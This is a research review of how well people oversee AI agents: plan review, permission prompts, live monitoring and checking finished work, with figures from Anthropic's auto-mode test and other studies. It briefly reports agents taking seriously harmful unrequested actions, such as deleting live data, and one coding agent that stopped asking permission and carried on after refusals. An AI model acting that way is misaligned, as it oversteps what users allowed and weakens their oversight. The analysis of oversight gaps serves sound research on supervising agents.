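The two experiments measured different outcomes, so this result may not conflict with *Plan-Then-Execute*, in which people who only edited the plan had the lowest mean accuracy. An agent that skips the second currency transaction fails the task without necessarily doing anything dangerous. Plan review could therefore reduce harmful actions and still leave the user with more incomplete or incorrect work. The comparisons also differ. In the earlier experiment, the agent wrote a plan in every group and only people's ability to edit it varied, so the experiment could not have detected a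 benefit from having a plan at all.

Interviews and other qualitative evidence in Chen and colleagues' comparison of strategies suggested that intervention depended partly on which controls users had, but also on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. The people who let the wrong Japanese itinerary through had a button to reject it, but they had the same difficulty recognising the risk because the action looked like any other step.

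As for what users preferred, no strategy was best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

### A system that combines both kinds of review

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which the user revises a plan with the agent, can step in during the run and approves risky actions. Its developers tested the benefit of human involvement by using a second language model to simulate the user. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and running code.

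The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 42.6% with help from a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. It completed 51.9%, or about 84 tasks compared with about 49 alone, when the simulated user ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person who had solved it.

The simulated user could comment on the plan, answer when the agent got stuck and asked for help, and supply a final answer if the agent gave none. The better-informed simulated user answered requests for help in 10% of the tasks and supplied the final answer in 18%, or about 29 tasks. If most of those final answers were correct, they alone would account for much of the gain of 35 tasks, and supplying a final answer is neither plan review nor monitoring. If most were wrong, the comments on the plan probably accounted for more of the gain. The completion rates are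 consistent with both possibilities.

The developers regard these results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can intervene at any time and not only when asked. But the simulated user had advantages of its own. It never got bored, and it had a worked solution, which few people have when they delegate a task. The developers instructed it to give only indirect guidance, yet it revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave a final answer. The simulated user also didn't watch the run, so the test doesn't show whether monitoring catches errors.

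Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Participants often edited the plan before the run, usually to add their own preferences, which the tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* did not allow for. Some found the agent followed its plan faithfully, while others were disappointed that it ignored their changes.

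During the run, participants noticed errors that were not apparent in the plan. The agent took Monday's price when the participant wanted a weekend price, and it assumed that a visitor to the aquarium did not live in Washington State. Participants did not always correct the errors they noticed. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough.

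The participants rated the system fairly easy to use, giving it an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a usability scale. But the study had no comparison group, and the developers gave examples of what each review can catch without counting how many errors people caught at each stage.

Neither evaluation separates the benefit of help with the plan from the benefit of help during the run. Even if user involvement in Magentic-UI is worthwhile overall, the results don't show whether a user with limited time should spend it on the plan or on the run.

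The four groups in *Plan-Then-Execute* show how much a combined comparison can hide. The difference between full involvement and none consists of three parts:

Effect of both = effect of planning alone + effect of execution alone + interaction

With the mean accuracies from that experiment, this gives:

0.02 = −0.07 − 0.01 + 0.10

The interaction is the extra gain or loss from combining plan editing and supervision, beyond their separate effects. In this sample, neither raised mean accuracy on its own. A researcher who had compared only the group with both and the group with neither would have seen a gain of two points and might have credited it to either one. The same gain could have come from useful plan editing and useless supervision, or the reverse.

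Researchers would have to test each type of review separately and then both together, with the same agent and tasks, to find out which helps. Magentic-UI would suit this experiment because its developers can independently turn on or off joint planning, help during the run, and the approval of risky actions.

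## How often do users catch errors once the agent is acting?

Estimates of the share of errors people catch after an agent has started work range from about one in twenty to about three in four. The lowest estimate comes from permission prompts late in a long session. The highest comes from people whose only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe, using an interface designed to help them.

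### At a permission prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous. To compare it with human review, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

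Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' overall rate is close to the 14% assumed for a wrong deletion in the worked example. At the late-session rate, the prompt in that example would save 1 instead of 2.8.

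People also added little to the classifier. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a change to it. The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete, because the article doesn't say how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the bad ones. That omission doesn't affect the human figure, but the test setting might. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that a bad command could do no harm. A developer with a live database might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software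 practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

The fall from 17% to 5% is uncertain too. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the vendor chose the command's position at random, the 5% group may include more fast clickers, which could explain part of the fall.

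The experiment shows that people are poor at catching a rare dangerous command at a prompt. No group of testers reviewed a plan, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught more that way. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but a rejection is not always a caught error.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

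In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. These reviews may work better than the experiment suggests if they are rare enough to get the user's full attention.

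People catch a larger share of bad requests when those requests are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each, six of them malicious. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description refused 45% of the malicious requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Reviewing was their only task, and the first few requests gave them reason to be suspicious.

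Some approval prompts don't contain the information users need to spot an error. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31. One example is a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, and the command doesn't show that code.

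### While watching the agent work

A person monitoring an agent has to decide whether to intervene while it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using dark patterns, website designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, typically something like a pre-ticked box that consents to sharing personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight.

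The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan shown as text beside it, and could pause the recording. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues' figures show that supervision helped in ten tasks, although they report that it helped in 14. In four others, everyone avoided the dark pattern under both conditions, and in the remaining two, participants did slightly worse when supervising. Each percentage for a single task comes from only 10 to 12 people.

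Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The supervisor's judgement mattered most in those five, where participants avoided the dark pattern 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. A less cautious agent would have left more for its supervisor to catch. All four general-purpose language models the researchers tested left the data-sharing box ticked.

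Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern by stopping the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly, for example by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulation they had not recognised. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

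Stopping the agent is a sensible response to a deceptive website, although it leaves the task unfinished. Every website in the study was deceptive, so the results can't show how often supervisors would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

People also let errors through when they supervised live runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The first includes results from the Magentic-UI sessions described earlier. Participants could take over at any time, but 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion ended with a wrong result.

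The failure rate ranged from one of nine pizza orders to 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the basket held three items, and the participant believed this although the browser showed only two.

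### When judging finished work

In the other two studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants did not have to intervene in time. They saw an agent's finished answer to a research question and the trace, and judged whether the answer was correct.

In the third study, each participant judged four answers using Magentic-UI's ordinary trace and four using a redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong. The redesign listed the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked everything to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers prepared these notes by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick.

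| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the published averages. The redesign did not help participants recognise more wrong answers, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Participants found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. With so few participants, all these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in speed could be due to chance.

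Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The study's 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it contained an obvious defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem.

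One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Another was in a timetable program that merged classes if one began exactly when the previous one ended. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate was 75% for the billing program and 8% for the timetable program. The researchers report that participants readily identified the obvious defects, but those defects have no comparable detection rate because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

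People who had missed a silent defect gave 43 ratings of their confidence that the code met every requirement, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident on average. They had spent much longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect.

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and this produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. For the billing program, a task-specific check such as entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error at once, while rerunning the supplied example would prove little.

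This experiment tests how well people judge finished work, not whether they can interrupt an agent in time. Participants had the complete code and could run it as often as they liked, while someone monitoring an agent may have only seconds before an irreversible action. But a subtle defect in working code may be harder to see than a command that deletes a database.

### Why people caught some errors and missed others

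| What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command at a permission prompt | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Malicious request at an ordinary prompt | Half of requests | 45% |
| Dark pattern in the five tasks where Operator had asked the user | Every task | 54% |
| Wrong answer to a research question | Half of answers | 54% |
| Silent defect in finished code | A third of tasks | 39% |

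The tasks are too different for the ranking to mean much, but comparisons within the studies help to explain the results.

Users can miss an error even when it is on the screen. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. A failed check is easier to notice because it interrupts the work and identifies the problem. Most of the errors in these studies gave no such signal. The refund defect produced a plausible total, and the estimated ticket price looked like any other price.

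People caught more problems when they knew what the result should be. Among those shopping alone in the dark-patterns study, 70% dealt with an extra item the website had slipped into the basket, since they had meant to buy only one. Only 20% avoided the dark pattern that disguised relevant information. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

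Past failures can teach people what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. These ratings are opinions, not detection rates, but behaviour during live runs suggests the same thing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users sometimes took over from an agent before anything had gone wrong, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors.

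A series of harmless actions seems to have the opposite effect. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests this, as does a result from the programming experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

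Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend over several months in 400 people who reviewed code changes submitted by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left fewer comments as they gained experience. The agents' code may have improved during that time, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

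Repetition does not always make people less careful. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Part of the gain may have come from practice, but participants also learned from the feedback that code they had trusted was wrong. A user who approves commands all day may never get that feedback.

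### Would reading the plan first help?

A plan gives users something to check the agent's actions against, but none of these studies compared people who had read a plan with people who had not. In the dark-patterns study, the agent's plan was on screen throughout the supervised tasks, and some participants relied on it alone.

Hossain and colleagues ran the closest test, varying what the prompt contained. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note misleads the agent, which copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems wrong only to someone who remembers the restriction and knows where the file's contents came from.

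Volunteers approved 55% of malicious requests with the ordinary prompt and 43% when the prompt also showed the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier events reduced approvals to 32.5%. A version that also stated the combined consequence of the agent's actions reduced them to 24%, but this last difference could be due to chance. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the final version raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and refusals of legitimate requests from 8% to 14%.

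These results suggest that people judge an action better when they can compare it with what they asked for. They don't show how much the restrictions alone contributed, because the log appeared at the same time. The prompt also repeated the restrictions when users had to decide, but a user who read a plan an hour earlier may have forgotten the relevant line.

Having the correct requirements in writing doesn't ensure that users catch errors, either. The programmers could reopen the full requirements at any time and still missed 61% of the silent defects. A plan may even make a wrong result more convincing. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps it followed from the plan "seem logical". Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's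 steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although each display came with different questions.

Reading the plan would probably help users most in catching actions that don't belong to any of its steps. It may not help them much in catching a wrong detail within an expected step. In the database task, an employee who sees a deletion while the agent is still copying records has a reason to stop it. But if the agent names the wrong table when it reaches the planned deletion, the employee may miss the error because they were expecting a deletion.

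## Where do users push back in everyday use?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts for single actions, according to the August 2026 article in which Anthropic announced auto mode as the default. People reject plans for many reasons, and both rates are compatible with almost any level of skill at catching errors, so the difference doesn't show that plan review catches more of them.

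### Why a 39% rejection rate is not a detection rate

Users reject some plans that contain a consequential error and some that don't. Let:

- *b* be the share of plans with a consequential error
- *T* be the share of those flawed plans that users reject
- *F* be the share of sound plans that users reject

Rejection rate = *b·T* + (1 − *b*)·*F*

Anthropic published only the rejection rate. If 30% of plans are flawed, two very different groups of users could produce it:

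| | Careful readers | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (*T*) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sound plans rejected (*F*) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| **Overall rejection rate** | **39%** | **39%** |
| Rejections that stopped a flawed plan | 69% | 31% |
| Approved plans that are still flawed | 5% | 30% |

The poor judges reject flawed and sound plans at almost the same rate, so their review barely lowers the share of flawed plans, which is about 30% both before review and among the plans they approve. If fewer than 39% of plans are flawed, the rejection rate is compatible with every value of *T* from 0 to 1.

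The same formula applies to prompts. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. Users would reject 3% of commands if they refused every dangerous one and 2% of the harmless ones. They would also reject 3% if they refused 2.9% of the harmless commands and only 14% of the dangerous ones, the share that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful user would also approve nearly all of those.

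Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than an error, such as wanting more detail or thinking of a better idea while reading. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described planning as a negotiation, in which they questioned the agent's choices and asked for revisions. If users eventually approve a version of every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejected drafts for every 100 approved plans, which could be ordinary redrafting.

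Refusing an agent's request for permission achieves less than objecting to its plan, because a refusal rules out one action and leaves the agent free to try another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped asking and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A user who dislikes the whole approach therefore has more reason to object when the agent presents the plan.

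The number of rejections also depends on how many plans and prompts a session contains. At these rates, 13 prompts lead to as many rejections on average as one plan, so a session with one plan and 100 prompts would have far more rejected prompts than rejected plans. The 3% covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

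### Do experienced users move from approving to watching?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), a study of Claude Code usage records, found that as users gain experience, they more often use full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

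Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that the rise in interruptions indicates some form of active monitoring.

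The two trends have different denominators, sessions and turns, which makes this hard to check. If the switch to auto-approve explains the whole rise in interruptions, users must interrupt much more often in auto-approved sessions than in others. Let *a* be the interruption rate in auto-approved sessions and *m* the rate in all other sessions, and assume that both have the same number of turns:

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

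0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

In the solution, users interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve (*a*) and 1% without it (*m*). That is possible, but Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately. If the real gap is smaller, something else must also have raised the interruption rate. Harder work may have contributed, since the study found that people interrupt more on complex tasks.

The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been keener to delegate from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

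Fatigue could explain why users auto-approve more, even if they aren't watching the agent more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that some people turn the prompts off. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A tired user could turn off the prompts and still interrupt occasionally, after glancing at the screen or remembering a requirement.

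Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns pass without an interruption, and the records don't show whether the user watched and saw nothing wrong or had left the room. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data more sceptically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Four extra interruptions per 100 turns is a small absolute increase, but it nearly doubles the rate.

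A change in the number of interventions also doesn't necessarily mean a change in attention, because people have less reason to step in when the agent performs better. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The evidence that users stop approving individual actions is much stronger than the evidence that they start watching instead. Data from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models also suggests that people supervise a smaller share of actions in complex tasks. Human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But a language model inferred this involvement from isolated actions, so it could have missed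 later reviews.

### Most pushback comes after the agent stops

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, whose logs open-source developers had chosen to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Pushback after the agent had stopped was about ten times as common, with users correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after 45.7% of turns.

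Short turns probably account for much of this. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so a user who disliked what the agent was doing could wait for it to finish. In ordinary programming, waiting does little harm because the user can usually undo an edit, but it would be a poor policy if the agent were about to delete a database.

The study also provides some evidence on whether people who delegate more monitor agents more closely. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, but the interruption rate stayed stable. If delegating more led people to monitor more actively, interruptions might have risen too. The comparison is indirect because it tracks the whole sample over time, not individual users as they gain experience.

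An agent can also ask for help before the user objects. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the study's summary, Anthropic says that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asks more than twice as often as people interrupt. In the detailed account, it instead says that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Both may be true. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that plan mode may affect how often it asks.

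Unlike Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it. It asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Their sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, while Anthropic's analysis covered 500,000 sessions from its wider user base, so both studies may be right about their own users. But a user can't count on an agent to stop whenever it is about to make a mistake.

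An objection after a turn, like a rejected plan, doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. A developer can complain about a misplaced button and miss an insecure login page. When a language model sorted the messages into categories, the most common type of user was an expert who fussed over details. Users pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote, but their objections didn't keep serious flaws out. When agents wrote nearly all of the code, each 1,000 committed lines introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. An automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

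### Serious harm under manual approval and in auto mode

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, mentioned earlier, measures harm, not user objections. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant fully reversible harm, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The two percentages count harm of 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic says manual approval did worse at every severity level it tested, but doesn't say how many sessions it graded.

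Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the risk per session were the same in both modes. Suppose that each mode has 100,000 sessions, that 63 of them involve serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those involve serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the agent tries more unusual things when it works alone, the share is 2.4%.

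Users choose their mode, and those working on live systems may prefer to approve actions manually, so manual sessions may include more work in which a mistake can reach a severity of 7. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent run for longer, which gives it more opportunities to do harm, so the comparison might understate the benefit of auto mode.

Users also write rules to avoid prompts, so a session can count as manually approved even though a rule lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may therefore never have appeared in a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code sets such broad rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier, so the comparison may partly measure gaps in users' rules rather than how well users read prompts. The comparison also includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and it doesn't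 show whether users had reviewed a plan.

### Why people plan, watch or check afterwards

The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues planned with agents mainly to settle the design in advance and save themselves the work of changing code later. A programming problem usually has many solutions, and one developer had learned that an agent left alone may choose one approach in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

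When planning, developers didn't always know how much detail an agent needed, and some wondered at what point explaining would take more effort than the agent saved. If they left out something that seemed obvious to them, such as a security requirement, the agent could overlook it.

The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Watching was also less useful when correcting an agent partway through didn't work. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't recover, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Some developers relied on warning signs, such as an unusually long run, instead of following every step.

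The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People who now give agents tasks that last hours may have more reason to watch the agents work.

The developers discussed checking finished work more than any other form of oversight. How carefully they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

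*Let the Agent Do It?* found a similar mixture a year later. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
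| Check the result afterwards | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

These shares overlap. About 74 respondents said they interrupt agents and about 43 said they let agents run with little monitoring, so at least ten must have said both. Many probably change their approach with the task. In the survey, 70.1% paid closer attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% paid less once an agent had proved reliable.

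Users also push back because oversight takes time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would skip reading the code, test whether it worked and ship it. Another pointed out that an agent stops being faster if the user has to click something every ten seconds. Among respondents, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

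People seem to pay more or less attention depending on what an action could do. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Looking more carefully at risky requests is sensible if users recognise them when they appear. But these answers are self-reported, and people may read less carefully than they believe.

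None of the reported answers is about reading a plan, so the survey can't show how common plan review is. But several developers in the earlier interviews checked the plan instead of the code after the run had finished, because a plan is much easier to check. One said they just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.

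## Does a stated plan predict what the agent does?

Checking the plan instead of the code, as several of those developers did, works only if the agent does what its plan says. Following a plan can mean completing its steps, completing them in order, or doing nothing important beyond them, and an agent may do one of these but not another. In the database task, an agent that never makes the backup has skipped a step. One that connects the website to the new database before copying the customers has done two steps out of order. One that completes all six steps correctly but also empties the table of past orders has gone beyond the plan, and may do more harm than the other two.

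Three studies compared agents' plans with their actions, but they defined following a plan differently. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a standard plan and scored the three senses of following a plan separately. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) let agents write their own plans and tested whether every step then appeared in order. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured the share of planned steps that appeared in order in real coding sessions.

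| | Source of the plan | Steps completed | Steps in order | Nothing beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The agent's standing instructions | Scored separately | Scored separately | Scored by kinds of extra activity |
| Oota and colleagues | The agent | All must appear | All must be in order | Extra actions allowed |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | The agent | Combined with order in one score | Combined with completion in one score | Extra actions do not raise the score |

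### How closely coding agents followed a standard plan

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, software that lets a language model fix bugs in programs. Its standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch) and test the fix (validation). The plan is the same for every bug, and the software doesn't enforce it.

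The researchers tried four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding. Besides the standard plan, they tested seven variations:

- no plan at all
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
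- the plan with reproduction moved after the patch
- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

Most of the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The experiment had 21,120 runs, including some repeats.

A program sorted every action into a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions. Each run then received three scores:

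Phase compliance = planned phases that occur at least once / phases in the plan

Order compliance = largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right order / phases in the plan

Phase fidelity = phases in the plan / different phases in the plan and the run combined

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores' product, so a low score on any one measure reduces it. Suppose an agent reads the code, edits it and stops. It has covered two of the four phases, both in the right order, and done nothing else. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding no other steps, so its overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. An agent that writes a test before reading the code, and then patches and validates, covers every phase but scores 0.75 for order.

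Phase fidelity comes closest to measuring whether an agent does anything beyond the plan, but it counts only the kinds of extra activity and doesn't measure how often they occur or how much harm they do. An agent scores 4/5, or 0.8, whether it runs the project's existing tests once or fifty times. Emptying a database table would probably lower its score by no more than running the tests does. An agent that edits the wrong program file still gets full credit for the patch phase.

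The next table gives average scores when the software repeated the standard plan every five steps. Each cell lists the score for runs that fixed the bug, then the score for runs that did not. The reminders raised overall compliance for DeepSeek-V3 compared with stating the plan only once, and left it about the same for the other models.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
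|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small covered nearly every phase in order but usually did something extra, often running the existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but left phases out. A user worried about unplanned actions might therefore prefer DeepSeek-V3, although its overall score is lower. When models other than Devstral-small skipped a phase, it was often reproduction.

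### Habit explains part of the compliance

Some agents did much the same without a plan. When the researchers removed the plan, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four phases in the usual order, and GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often skipping the reproduction phase. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it.

A plan that describes an agent's habits predicts its behaviour well, but that doesn't help a user much if they want the agent to do something else. When the researchers moved the reproduction step after the patch in the plan, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first, and its order score was only 0.71 to 0.75. When they deleted reproduction from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still did it, although less consistently than with no plan at all. DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to go straight from navigation to the patch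 when the plan told it to, but it also tended to do that without a plan.

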